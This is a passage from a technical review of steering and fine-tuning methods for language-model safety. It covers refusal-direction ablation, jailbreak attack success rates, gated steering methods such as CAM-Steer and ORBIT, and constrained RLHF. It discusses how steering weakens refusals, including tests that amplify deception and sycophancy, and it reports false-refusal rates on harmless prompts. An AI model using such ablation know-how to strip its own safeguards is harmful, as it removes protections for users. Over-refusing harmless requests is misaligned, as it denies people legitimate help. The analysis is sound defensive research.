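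Li and Kasneci conclude that additional directions overlap with the intended effect, so removing them damages that effect without making the model proportionally safer. They cite Wollschläger and colleagues, who found weaker directions in higher-dimensional refusal cones. But Wollschläger and colleagues ablated those directions one at a time, and ablating several independent ones together had a larger effect.

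### Why every rank can reach the same solutions

This reading has a more basic problem, which Li and Kasneci don't discuss. Removing a subspace from one fixed vector always gives the same result as removing some single direction from it.

Let P be the projection onto a subspace S of any rank. The part of a steering vector v that lies in S is u = Pv, which is a single vector however many directions S has. Ablating S from v therefore leaves v − u.

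Now ablate only the direction of u. This removes

((u·v) / |u|²) u

The remainder v − u is at right angles to everything in S, including u. So u·v = u·u = |u|², the fraction equals 1, and the ablation removes exactly u. (If u is zero, S contains no part of v, and removing any one direction from S changes nothing either.)

For example, let v = (3, 4, 12), and let S be the plane spanned by the first two axes. Ablating S removes (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 12). The single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has an inner product of 5 with v, so ablating that direction also removes (3, 4, 0).

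Conversely, a larger subspace can reproduce any result of removing a single direction r from v. It can contain r plus other directions at right angles to both r and v, which remove nothing from v. Removing one, two, four or eight directions can therefore produce exactly the same set of repaired vectors, and stretching them back to the original length doesn't change this.

The argument holds only if each steering vector has a separate subspace, as it did in the experiment. Li and Kasneci learned the removed direction independently for each vector, using an algorithm that takes one vector at a time. Training at several strengths makes no difference, because αv differs from v only in length.

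The best achievable result is therefore the same at every rank, as is the best compromise between safety and the intended effect. The second direction cannot have forced the method to damage the power-seeking effect, because the rank-2 search could have reached the rank-1 solution. Anyone with the learned subspace could check this by computing u and ablating only its direction, which should reproduce the rank-2 results.

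The experiment therefore gives no information about how many directions refusal has. In particular, it is not evidence against the idea that refusal involves other directions, and that this is why steering vectors still weaken safety after ablation.

#### What "removing a component" can do

The same geometry affects the claim that the harm comes from a separable component of the steering vector. After removing a component, the method restores the vector's length, so the repaired vector can be any vector of that length less than 90° from the original. It can therefore have a component that the original lacked.

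Suppose the first axis is the intended behaviour and the second is refusal, so the vector v = (10, 0) has no refusal component. Ablating r = (0.6, −0.8) removes (3.6, −4.8) and leaves (6.4, 4.8), which becomes (8, 6) when stretched back to length 10. The vector now pushes the model toward refusal, even though the method only removed a component. This can explain why a repaired vector can make the model refuse half of all harmless requests when nothing limits false refusals.

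An added push toward refusal doesn't fully explain the safety gains, because it would become a push away from refusal when the strength α changes sign. Li and Kasneci trained with both positive and negative strengths, and under one automated attack, the repaired vectors lowered Qwen 7B's attack success rate by more than 30 points at α = −1 and about 19 points at α = 1. The model's response must therefore be non-linear, at least at these strengths.

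For each behaviour tested, there is a vector fairly close to the original that keeps most of the intended effect with far less harm to safety. But any vector can be split into two parts at right angles in countless ways, so finding a useful split doesn't show that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part.

### Search or noise?

With the same solutions available at every rank, differences between the ranks must come from the search or from noise in the measurements. Much of the difference in attack success could be noise. The benchmark tests 100 harmful requests under seven attack conditions, giving 700 results. If these were independent yes-or-no outcomes, chance would typically shift the difference between two rates of about 17% by 2 points, which is about the size of the rank-2 advantage. This is only a rough guide, because results for the same request are not independent.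 The reduction for the rank-1 power-seeking vector is also 6.1 points when calculated from Li and Kasneci's detailed results but 6.8 in the comparison of ranks, a discrepancy nearly as large as the gap between one direction and eight.

The false refusal rates for one and two directions differ by only 0.6 points. Matching figures elsewhere in the paper suggest that these rates come from the 250 XSTest prompts, in which case the gap would be one and a half prompts (a partial refusal counts as half).

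The lost power-seeking effect is harder to attribute to noise, but the search could explain it. When Li and Kasneci loosened the tolerance ε from 0.001 to 0.01 while removing a single direction in Qwen 14B, attack success fell from 2.7 points below the unsteered level to 4.0 points below, and the power-seeking effect fell from 1.52 to 0.65. The rank-2 result in Qwen 7B shows a similar trade-off, with less effect and more safety. Its search may have stopped at a different compromise between the two, because the starting directions are random and the adjustable weights influence where training settles.

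This makes the experiment a useful test of whether extra directions make good settings harder to find, although Li and Kasneci didn't set out to measure that. Extra directions usually also change what an intervention can achieve, but here they change only the search. With the brevity vector, the reduction in attack success shrinks steadily from 12.3 points for one direction to 10.3 for eight, which may mean that the search becomes slightly less effective. However, the drop is small enough to be noise, and the power-seeking results show no steady trend. Repeating each search from many random starts and comparing the final training losses would settle the question better than more attack tests.

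### When the number of directions matters

The equivalence fails when an intervention must use the same subspace for several vectors. Take v = (3, 4, 12) again, along with w = (4, −3, 12). Ablating the first two axes turns both into (0, 0, 12). Ablating the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) does this for v but leaves w unchanged, because w is at right angles to that direction. No single direction works for both, because the parts to be removed, (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0), point in different directions.

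For one precisely defined task, we can calculate the number of directions required. *LEACE* (2023) studies edits that make classes of activations, such as those from harmful and harmless requests, indistinguishable to every linear classifier. It proves that an edit does this exactly when all the classes have the same average activation afterwards. An edit that multiplies activations by a matrix and adds a constant must therefore remove every difference between the class averages.

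With two classes, there is only one difference between class means, so ablating it is enough. With harmless requests and three kinds of harmful ones, the differences can span up to three directions, though one direction would still be enough if they all lay along one line. The data determine how many directions are needed, and choosing a better single direction doesn't change that number. But the theorem concerns what a linear classifier can detect. A model may stop refusing without complete erasure, or it may use information that no linear classifier detects.

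Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared one, two, three and five directions on real activations. Their addition tests provide little evidence about rank, because directions added with fixed strengths combine into one steering vector, but their ablation tests are informative. They ablated each subspace in the middle third of the model's layers and counted the replies that no longer refused and were still coherent. For safety refusals, where one direction is enough, ablating three or five lowered this count for Qwen 2.5 3B because more replies became incoherent.

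When the models were instructed to decline everything, Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing even with five directions ablated. In the Qwen model, ablation reduced refusals but also damaged coherence. Each setting had only 50 prompts, with three replies to each. Wang, Miehling and colleagues obtained the directions by summarising differences between activations, without optimising them for their effect on the model. A subspace found by searching for that effect might do better, as the independent directions in Gemma 2 2B suggest.

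Several steering vectors can also share one subspace, which would let developers repair new vectors without spending 90 minutes on each. Li and Kasneci found that the directions learned for their three behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84 within each model, so they were related but not identical. They averaged Qwen 7B's three directions and removed the average from a new vector for sycophancy. The original sycophancy vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction cut that increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned specifically for sycophancy brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

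Removing the whole three-dimensional subspace that the learned directions span might close part of this gap. For the sycophancy vector alone, removing some single direction would give the same result, but finding that direction requires first projecting the vector onto the subspace. A fair test of whether several directions help would therefore compare the shared subspace with the average direction on many new vectors. The test would also need to measure the intended effects, because a larger subspace fixed in advance could remove more of each vector's useful part.

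## How do steering methods combine several safety directions, and what do they gain?

Adding several vectors at fixed strengths is equivalent to adding a single combined vector. The main designs therefore vary the mixture with the input, change the activation by something other than addition, or do both.

### Deciding when to steer

The simplest way to use the input is to let it set the strength. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at each layer to tell activations on undesirable text, such as toxic comments, from activations on neutral text. The classifier's output g(h), a number between 0 and 1, then scales an existing intervention T:

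h' = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

If T adds αd, this simplifies to h' = h + g(h)αd. The method still uses one direction, but the gate g lets the steering strength vary between requests. In the earlier example of over-refusal, where the threshold was 5, no fixed strength could make the model refuse a harmful request at 4 without also refusing a harmless one at 4.5. Suppose the gate is 1 for the harmful request and 0.1 for the harmless one. Steering by 1.5 then moves them to 5.5 and 4.65, so the model refuses only the harmful one. The gate must use information other than the refusal component, because that component is higher for the harmless request.

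Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that their gates consistently improved the trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general performance. A method with several directions and gates may therefore beat a fixed vector because of its gates alone, so it is fairer to compare it with a single gated direction.

### Learned gates and orthogonal vectors

MAT-Steer extends gating to several safety goals. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, give each goal t its own vector θₜ and its own gate:

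h' = h + G₁(h)θ₁ + G₂(h)θ₂ + … , where Gₜ(h) = σ(wₜ·h + bₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The method then rescales h' to the length of h. Because the gates work token by token, the bias vector can strongly affect a word that tends to prompt a biased answer while barely affecting the words around it.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates until the steered activations from bad answers, as a group, resemble the activations from good answers. Three penalties help prevent conflicts. One keeps the gates closed on good answers, another limits how many gates open on bad answers, and the third discourages overlap between the vectors, measured by their squared cosine similarity.

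One joint intervention raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 49.9% to 61.9% for truthfulness, from 48.1% to 57.6% for toxicity and from 51.8% to 60.3% for bias. The best fine-tuning baseline reached 56.1%, 55.9% and 57.5% respectively.

The gates seem to have contributed more than the separation of the vectors. Removing the penalty on overlap between vectors lowered the score on the truthfulness test by 2.3 percentage points. Removing the limit on gates for bad answers lowered it by 3.9 points, and no longer keeping the gates closed on good answers lowered it by 4.6. This fits the earlier finding that directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. Nguyen and colleagues did not include a version with one gated vector in these component tests, so the tests don't show how much the extra directions added.

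### Steering with a classifier's gradient

K-Steering does without separate vectors. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognise several behaviours from an activation, with a score fₖ(h) for each behaviour k. To steer, they define a loss and move the activation one step against its gradient:

L(h) = −(average score of the wanted behaviours) + (average score of the unwanted ones)

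h' = h − α∇L(h)

If the classifier were linear, with fₖ(h) = wₖ·h + bₖ, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the method would add the same vector to every activation. The direction depends on the activation only because the classifier is non-linear. This network is piecewise linear, so for a given set of targets the method in effect has many fixed vectors, and the activation determines which one it adds.

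K-Steering's loss averages the scores, so a large rise in one can make up for no rise in another. Luke Marks, one of the method's developers, described a likely consequence in an early blog post. When the developers steered toward three conversational tones at once, one tone sometimes almost disappeared. This happened in most combinations with averaged vectors and occasionally with K-Steering. Marks suggested taking several smaller steps, since each step recomputes the gradient. In later tests, this generally helped, though each extra step required more computation.

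Oozeer and colleagues tested tones and debating styles, not safety. In OLMo 2 7B, K-Steering raised the average probability that a separate classifier gave to the target tones by 37 percentage points for one target, 21 for two and 9 for three. Much of this decline may be arithmetic, because they describe a classifier whose probabilities add up to 1, in which case the average over three targets can't exceed one third. If six tones started with equal probabilities, the most that any method could gain would be 83 points with one target, 33 with two and 17 with three. K-Steering would then have achieved 44%, 63% and 54% of the possible gain, with no steady decline as targets were added.

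The comparison with plain vector addition is also less clear than the classifier results suggest. An AI judge compared the two methods in 15 cases, which the researchers chose because the classifier measured the largest differences there. The judge preferred K-Steering in ten of the 15, but in only two of the five cases with three targets.

### Shared and separate subspaces

A penalty on overlap can be counterproductive if two behaviours overlap because they depend on something in common. Multi-Subspace Representation Steering (MSRS) therefore gives each behaviour its own block of directions and adds a block that all of them share. In *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find the shared block by singular value decomposition of the behaviours' average activations. They then remove this block from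 each behaviour's activations and decompose what is left, so that complex behaviours get more directions than simple ones.

Training then refines the directions and learns how to use them:

h' = h + RᵀM(h)(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are the directions, Rh contains the activation's current components along them, and Wh + b contains the target values for those components. A small network computes the matrix M(h) from the activation, giving each direction a weight between 0 and 1. If the directions are at right angles, a weight of 1 moves a component all the way to its target, and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged.

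Separating the behaviours helped the model both follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests. In Llama 3 8B, MSRS raised the win rate for instruction following from 12% to 36% and the refusal score from 0.491 to 0.529. Training both behaviours in one undivided subspace gave a win rate of 30% and a refusal score of 0.451, below the unsteered model's. The two versions scored the same on a test of bias, however.

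MSRS also provides some of the clearest evidence that each goal becomes harder to improve as more are added. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues trained it on up to ten behaviours at once. The gains were largest with two or three behaviours, weakened from about five, and disappeared for some behaviours at nine or ten. The researchers attribute the decline to the shared block, where strong behaviours such as refusal crowd out weaker ones. The number of directions grew with the number of behaviours, so a lack of directions probably wasn't the main problem.

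### One rotation for several behaviours

ORBIT, by Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training of this kind. For each behaviour, it takes the difference in means and a second direction that captures much of the remaining variation, then builds one subspace containing all these directions. At each token, it measures the activation's component along each difference in means. The gate for a behaviour opens only if this component is negative, meaning the activation points away from the wanted behaviour, and opens further as the component becomes more negative. ORBIT weights the directions by these gates to form a target, then rotates the part of the activation in the subspace to point at the target without changing its length.

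This example leaves out the second directions. Suppose the first two axes represent two wanted behaviours and the activation is (−3, −4, 12). The gates are 3 and 4, so the target is (0.6, 0.8). The part in the subspace, (−3, −4), has length 5 and becomes (3, 4). The result is (3, 4, 12), which still has length 13.

To test whether the joint subspace matters, Ghasemi and colleagues also rotated the activation separately for each behaviour and combined the results in several ways. When the targets were empathy and sycophancy, none of these versions raised sycophancy above 2.0 on a ten-point scale, about where it began, while ORBIT raised it to 3.4. When the target was a concise and expert tone, ORBIT had only a slight advantage, with an average score of 7.0, compared with at most 6.9 for the alternatives and 6.6 without steering.

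After rotating, ORBIT can add vectors in an optional "boost" step. For pairs of character traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average score rose from about 1.7 without steering to 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with the boost, so more than half of the gain came from addition. ORBIT also intervenes throughout the model, whereas the plain addition it was compared with acted at a single layer.

Most of these tests strengthened traits, including deception and sycophancy. The only test that suppressed traits made a model more casual and less expert. The results on hallucination suggested that the same behaviour can be easy to make worse but hard to improve, so these tests provide little evidence about using ORBIT for safety.

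The rankings of these methods also depend on who runs the test. On HelpSteer, a dataset for rating the quality of replies, Jiang and colleagues found that MSRS and MAT-Steer both made Llama 3 8B more helpful and coherent. In a comparison by Ghasemi and colleagues on the same dataset and model, both methods scored below the unsteered model on both measures, and ORBIT scored slightly above it. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the others they test, or the trained methods may depend heavily on their data and settings, which would make them harder to optimise in practice.

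### CAM-Steer, step by step

CAM-Steer, from September 2026, deals with several harm categories in one prompt. Wang, Huang and colleagues start with 200 safe prompts and 200 harmful prompts for each of seven categories from the labelled dataset BeaverTails. At one layer, they average the last-token activations for each set of prompts. They scale these averages to length 1 and use them as reference points, s for safe prompts and uₖ for harmful prompts in category k. The safety direction dₖ points from the harmful average to the safe one.

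The first step for a new prompt is to estimate a risk score for each category. With z = h/|h|, the method computes

mₖ = z·uₖ − z·s

which is larger when the activation resembles the harmful prompts more than the safe ones. A separate set of prompts fixes the scale. The score wₖ is 0 up to the value that 95% of safe prompts stay below, and 1 from the median value for harmful prompts in that category, with a straight line in between. If these two values are 0.10 and 0.20 for privacy violations, a prompt with m = 0.16 gets a risk score of 0.6. Suppose the same prompt scores 0.8 for financial crime and 0 for everything else.

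Next, the method removes the component along z from each dₖ and rescales the remainder to length 1, which gives gₖ. It then blends these into a single direction d by taking the weighted sum w₁g₁ + … + w₇g₇ and rescaling it to length 1. If gₖ is (1, 0, 0) for privacy and (0, 1, 0) for financial crime, d is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The risk scores also determine how far to turn. Each category has a maximum angle φₖ, and the angle for the prompt is

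θ = (largest wₖ) × (Σwₖφₖ / Σwₖ)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum angle is 22.5° for privacy and 37.5° for financial crime. Multiplying their weighted average, about 31°, by the largest score, 0.8, gives an angle of about 25°.

Finally, CAM-Steer rotates the activation toward the blended direction:

h' = |h|(cos θ · z + sin θ · d)

An activation of (0, 0, 10) becomes roughly (2.5, 3.4, 9.1), which still has length 10. The method makes this change once, at the last token of the prompt, and the model then writes its reply as usual. If every risk score is 0, the activation doesn't change.

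### Results on prompts that combine harms

Wang, Huang and colleagues first tested 200 prompts from each category and used an AI judge to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAM-Steer had an average defence success rate of 92.7%, compared with 87.1% for plain vector addition and 72.4% without steering. It also raised the rate from 86.4% to 93.8% on Qwen3 8B and from 94.4% to 97.5% on Gemma 2 9B.

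They then used 628 prompts that BeaverTails labels with two to five of the seven categories. The defence success rates were:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.3% | 76.1% | 95.7% |
| Plain vector addition | 81.7% | 86.0% | 95.4% |
| MAT-Steer | 84.6% | 75.2% | 95.4% |
| K-Steering | 78.2% | 84.1% | 95.4% |
| ORBIT (better of two versions) | 82.5% | 78.8% | 95.7% |
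| CAM-Steer | 88.9% | 87.7% | 97.0% |

CAM-Steer was the only method in the table to improve all three models. K-Steering helped Llama considerably but made Qwen less safe, while MAT-Steer helped Qwen and made Llama less safe, both by smaller amounts. These results show that a method that can control several behaviours does not necessarily handle several harms.

The gains were smaller than on the prompts sampled by category. As a share of the possible improvement, they fell from 54% to 33% in Qwen, from 74% to 49% in Llama and from 55% to 30% in Gemma. This suggests that combined harms are harder to steer against, although the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways, such as how often each category appears. The gain from plain addition also fell in Llama, from 53% to 41%, so the difficulty isn't specific to methods with several directions.

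With CAM-Steer, the share of prompts that Llama handled safely rose from 85.0% with two harms to 85.5% with three, 92.0% with four and 92.9% with five. These results give no sign that prompts get steadily harder as they involve more harms. Perhaps prompts with many harms are also more obviously harmful. The five-harm figure comes from only 28 prompts, so a single reply changes it by 3.6 percentage points.

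CAM-Steer's lead over plain addition in Llama also shrinks, from 5.6 points on the prompts sampled by category to 1.7 on the combined ones, or 11 prompts out of 628. When Wang, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the directions from other random samples, CAM-Steer's result ranged from 86.0%, the same as plain addition, to 87.7%. Adding a fixed vector therefore blocked combined harms nearly as well as CAM-Steer in this model, but it caused more false refusals.

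### Where the gain comes from

Wang, Huang and colleagues replaced one part of CAM-Steer at a time and measured the loss in defence success rate, in percentage points:

| Replacement | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One risk detector and one direction | 5.8 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Equal weights for all directions | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Only the direction with the highest risk | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
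| Same angle for every steered prompt | 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| Addition instead of rotation | 6.4 | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Addition that moves the activation equally far | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The version in the first row uses a single direction, but it also replaces seven risk detectors with one, so its loss of up to 5.8 points may not come from the directions alone. The second row separates the two effects better because equal weights keep the blend close to the average of the seven directions. The method then in effect rotates toward one fixed direction while keeping its detailed risk scores. This version still achieved 75% of the full method's improvement over the unsteered model in Qwen, 87% in Llama and 57% in Gemma. Much of the benefit of having categories therefore comes from recognising harmful prompts and deciding how strongly to steer.

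This makes sense if the usual safe reply is a refusal, which withholds help with every harm at once. The direction would matter more if the model had to answer one part of a request and decline another. The component tests also used the prompts sampled by category, so these figures may understate how much the blend helps with combined harms.

Replacing rotation with addition did the most damage in every model. At face value, the form of the update matters more than the number of directions. But the two operations are closely related. For any angle below 90°, adding |h| tan θ · d to the activation gives

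h + |h| tan θ · d = |h|(z + tan θ · d)

This vector has length |h|/cos θ. Rescaling it to length |h| gives |h|(cos θ · z + sin θ · d), which is the result of CAM-Steer's rotation.

The additive version in the test used sin θ instead of tan θ, which gives a smaller push. At 45°, for example, sin θ is 0.71 and tan θ is 1. Wang, Huang and colleagues also tried this weaker addition with rescaling, which at 45° amounts to a rotation of about 35°. It lost 5.8 points in Qwen, 6.9 in Llama and 0.9 in Gemma. They take this as support for rotation itself. In Llama and Gemma, however, the maximum angles are 75° or less, so addition with rescaling and the right strength would give identical results. For these two models, the test shows only that rotating by less than the tuned angle works less well.

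The last row of the table supports this reading. When addition moved the activation as far as rotation did, about three-quarters of the loss disappeared.

Qwen is different because its maximum angles are 120° to 150°. Rotating an activation past 90° reverses its component along the original direction, which adding the blended direction can't do. At 150°, cos θ is −0.87 and sin θ is 0.5, so the new activation points more strongly away from the original than toward the safety direction. Rotating instead of adding may well matter at these angles, but such a large change is hard to call a gentle push toward safety.

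All these variants inherited settings from the full method. A single direction with its own detector and a newly tuned angle might come closer to the full method's results. Comparing it with CAM-Steer on the combined prompts would be the best test of what the extra directions add.

### False refusals and tuning

CAM-Steer's clearest advantage over adding a fixed vector is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. On 200 harmless prompts from XSTest, where a higher score means fewer false refusals, Llama scored 94.5% without steering, 96.0% with CAM-Steer, 87.0% with K-Steering and 85.0% with a fixed vector. But AdaSteer, which adjusts steering strength using one direction for refusal and one for harmfulness, scored 98.5%, so avoiding false refusals doesn't require harm categories.

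CAM-Steer also didn't lower any model's score on six tests of harmless use, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. It intervened on none of the prompts in Qwen, 3.8% in Llama and 16.2% in Gemma, where the interventions were mostly weak. The higher rate in Gemma shows that the 5% allowance for safe prompts doesn't always hold for other kinds of text.

The risk scores tell categories apart imperfectly, especially in Llama. If we pick one prompt that belongs to a category and one that doesn't, the first gets the higher score for that category 83% to 97% of the time in Qwen, depending on the category, but only 69% to 80% in Llama. Yet Llama had the largest safety gain, which again suggests that CAM-Steer relies partly on signs of harm that the categories share.

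Developers must also choose the categories in advance. On seven categories not used to build the directions, such as animal abuse and terrorism, CAM-Steer raised Qwen's defence success rate only from 94.1% to 95.6%. With directions built for seven known families of jailbreaks, CAM-Steer raised the rate on such attacks from 76.1% to 82.0%. From the same baseline, ORBIT raised it to 77.3% and MAT-Steer lowered it to 63.0%.

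Tuning CAM-Steer took surprisingly few trials, at most 42 per model. Wang, Huang and colleagues first tried seven angles shared by all seven categories, then adjusted each category's angle in turn, with five options for each. Testing every combination of the five options would take 5⁷ = 78,125 trials. The method also worked about as well in Qwen with 10 harmful prompts per category as with 200, and it improved safety at every layer they tried. The angles don't transfer between models, since the best maximum angle for privacy was 22.5° in Llama, 75° in Gemma and 150° in Qwen. All three models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether such a short search would be enough for much larger ones.

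## What happens when several safety goals are trained into the weights together?

Steering gives developers only a handful of settings to adjust, such as strengths and angles. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, which leaves far more room for a compromise between safety goals. A compromise can still be hard to find, because a training step that makes a model safer may also make it less helpful. Researchers have tried to reduce this conflict by setting limits on some goals, correcting the training steps and changing the data.

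### How gradients conflict

Training computes a gradient for each goal. Gradients here are descent gradients, which point in the direction that improves the goal fastest. A small step helps a goal if its inner product with that goal's gradient is positive and hurts the goal if it is negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients for two goals are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1.8, 2.4). Their inner product is −1.8, so they conflict. Adding them gives the step (−0.8, 2.4). This step's inner product is 7.2 with g₂ and −0.8 with g₁, so it improves the second goal but makes the first worse.

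One remedy is to remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁' = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (0.64, 0.48)

g₂' = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₁|²) g₁ = (0, 2.4)

The sum is now (0.64, 2.88). Its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 0.64 and 5.76, so both goals improve, though the second improves less than before. Correcting only one gradient is less reliable. *NeuronGuard* (2026) picks which of the two to correct at random. If the corrected gradient is then added to the other one, correcting g₂ improves both goals in this example, but correcting g₁ does not.

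The corrected step equals 2.8g₁ + 1.2g₂, a weighted sum with 70% of the weight on the first goal. Correcting gradients this way therefore amounts to choosing new weights for the goals at every step.

When the two gradients conflict, their plain sum hurts the first goal only if the cosine between them is below −|g₁|/|g₂|. Here g₂ is three times as long as g₁, so the threshold is −1/3, and the cosine of −0.6 is below it. If the gradients had equal lengths, their sum could never hurt either goal.

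When two goals both have nonzero gradients, some small training step improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A model is Pareto-critical when no small step improves every goal at once. Until training reaches such a point, it doesn't have to sacrifice one goal to improve the other.

### Limiting harm while improving helpfulness

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that score highly. If people give only one overall preference, they must decide for themselves how to weigh an informative reply against a harmless one.

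In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators check each reply for 14 categories of harm, then rank the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. So a little of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from asking people to combine the two in one judgement.

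These rankings were used to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost is positive for replies that the model classes as harmful and negative for safe ones. The language model then learns to

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C ≤ −d

where d sets the safety margin. Training maximises the average of R − λ(C + d). The multiplier λ acts as a weight on harmlessness that changes during training, by the same primal-dual method that Li and Kasneci used to repair steering vectors.

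Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to meet the limit, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost instead. The average can meet the limit even when some replies seriously violate it. If nine replies have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, below a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average.

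Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of replies that people judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%. People also rated the final model more helpful than the original by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to being preferred in about 89% of comparisons.

Some of these gains come from new prompts rather than the constraint, because the researchers added prompts in the second and third rounds after trying to break the model. A better test of the constraint is their comparison with seven fixed weights on harmlessness, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF.

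This is a little surprising in theory, because if λ settles at some value, training with that value as a fixed weight should have the same stationary points. Changing the weight during training may lead to a better solution, or the best fixed weight may be one that Dai and colleagues didn't try, since they tested nothing between 2 and 5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, so it is not settled whether the multiplier has to adapt.

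The constraint also depends on the cost model, which classified about 86% of test replies correctly when trained on data from all three rounds. Training can meet the limit while the language model still produces harm that the cost model misses.

### Setting limits without a reward model

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents MOPO, a method that applies limits directly to preference pairs, without training a reward or cost model. MOPO produced the three-goal results from Agnihotri's dissertation described earlier.

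Let p(y) be the probability that people prefer reply y to an alternative on the primary goal, and let qₖ(y) be the same probability for secondary goal k. MOPO maximises the average of p, minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, while keeping the average of each qₖ above its minimum. For given multipliers λₖ, the best solution multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by a factor proportional to

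exp((p(y) + λ₁q₁(y) + λ₂q₂(y) + …) / τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two replies. Reply A has p = 0.8 for helpfulness and q = 0.2 for harmlessness, while reply B has p = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Let τ be 0.5. If λ is 0, harmlessness has no influence, and A becomes e^0.6 ≈ 1.8 times as likely as B. If λ is 1, p + q is 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, and B becomes e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as likely as A.

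Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the multiplier of each secondary goal by the primal-dual method.
2. Recompute the factor for each reply in the dataset.
3. Train the model to imitate these replies, giving more weight to those with larger factors.

MOPO uses a pessimistic estimate of each qₖ because a small dataset can make the model look safer than it is. Its automatic minimums are less useful as safety standards because they can fall as performance falls. MOPO regularly resets them to a fraction β of the model's recent performance. With β = 0.9, if performance on a goal fell to the minimum after each of five resets, it would end at 59% of its original level. Developers who need a firm standard would have to fix the minimum in advance.

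Agnihotri and colleagues prove that suitably chosen minimums lead to a Pareto-optimal solution. They consider the condition in their proof too conservative and too demanding to check in practice, so the rule they use has no such guarantee.

They tested MOPO on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using separate reward models to score the replies. These are the average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order:

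| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO (weighted sum) | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| RiC (target scores in the prompt) | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.43, 0.46 |
| PARM (reward model guides the writing) | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.48 |
| MOPO | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on both goals in all three models. It led the other methods less consistently. RiC scored slightly higher on harmlessness in Llama, and PARM scored slightly higher on helpfulness in Mistral, though both differences are within the variation between runs.

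### Correcting the training step

Limits control the balance between goals over many steps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, instead correct each step as it happens. Their method, RACO, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Each goal has its own preferences and so its own gradient gᵢ. The developer chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1, which give the ordinary weighted step

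g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

RACO then adjusts this step:

1. Find non-negative numbers pᵢ, adding up to 1, that minimise G·g₀ + c|g₀||G|, where G = p₁g₁ + … + pₘgₘ.
2. Reduce any pᵢ that exceeds the developer's weight: p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ). Let G̃ = p̃₁g₁ + … + p̃ₘgₘ.
3. Change the model's weights in proportion to g₀ + c|g₀| G̃/|G̃|. If G̃ is zero, use g₀ alone.

Without the second step, this is an earlier method called conflict-averse gradient descent. Among all steps within a distance c|g₀| of the weighted step, it picks the one that makes the smallest improvement across the goals as large as possible. The constant c is between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary weighted step. The search adds little computation because it involves only one number per goal, and there is an exact formula for two goals. However, training needs a separate gradient for each goal.

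Chen and colleagues added the second step, called clipping, because the earlier method can favour a goal that the developer considers unimportant. They give an example in which two goals, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, always prefer opposite replies. The gradients are g₁ = (−1, 1.76) and g₂ = (1, −0.24), so the weighted step is (0.9, −0.14). The first step of the method gives p = (0.69, 0.31), which puts most of the correction on the goal with 5% of the weight. The correction then points partly against the weighted step, with a cosine of −0.46. Clipping changes p to (0.05, 0.31) and raises the cosine to 0.98.

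The same example shows what clipping costs. These are the losses, where lower is better:

| | First goal | Second goal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Without clipping, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| With clipping, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

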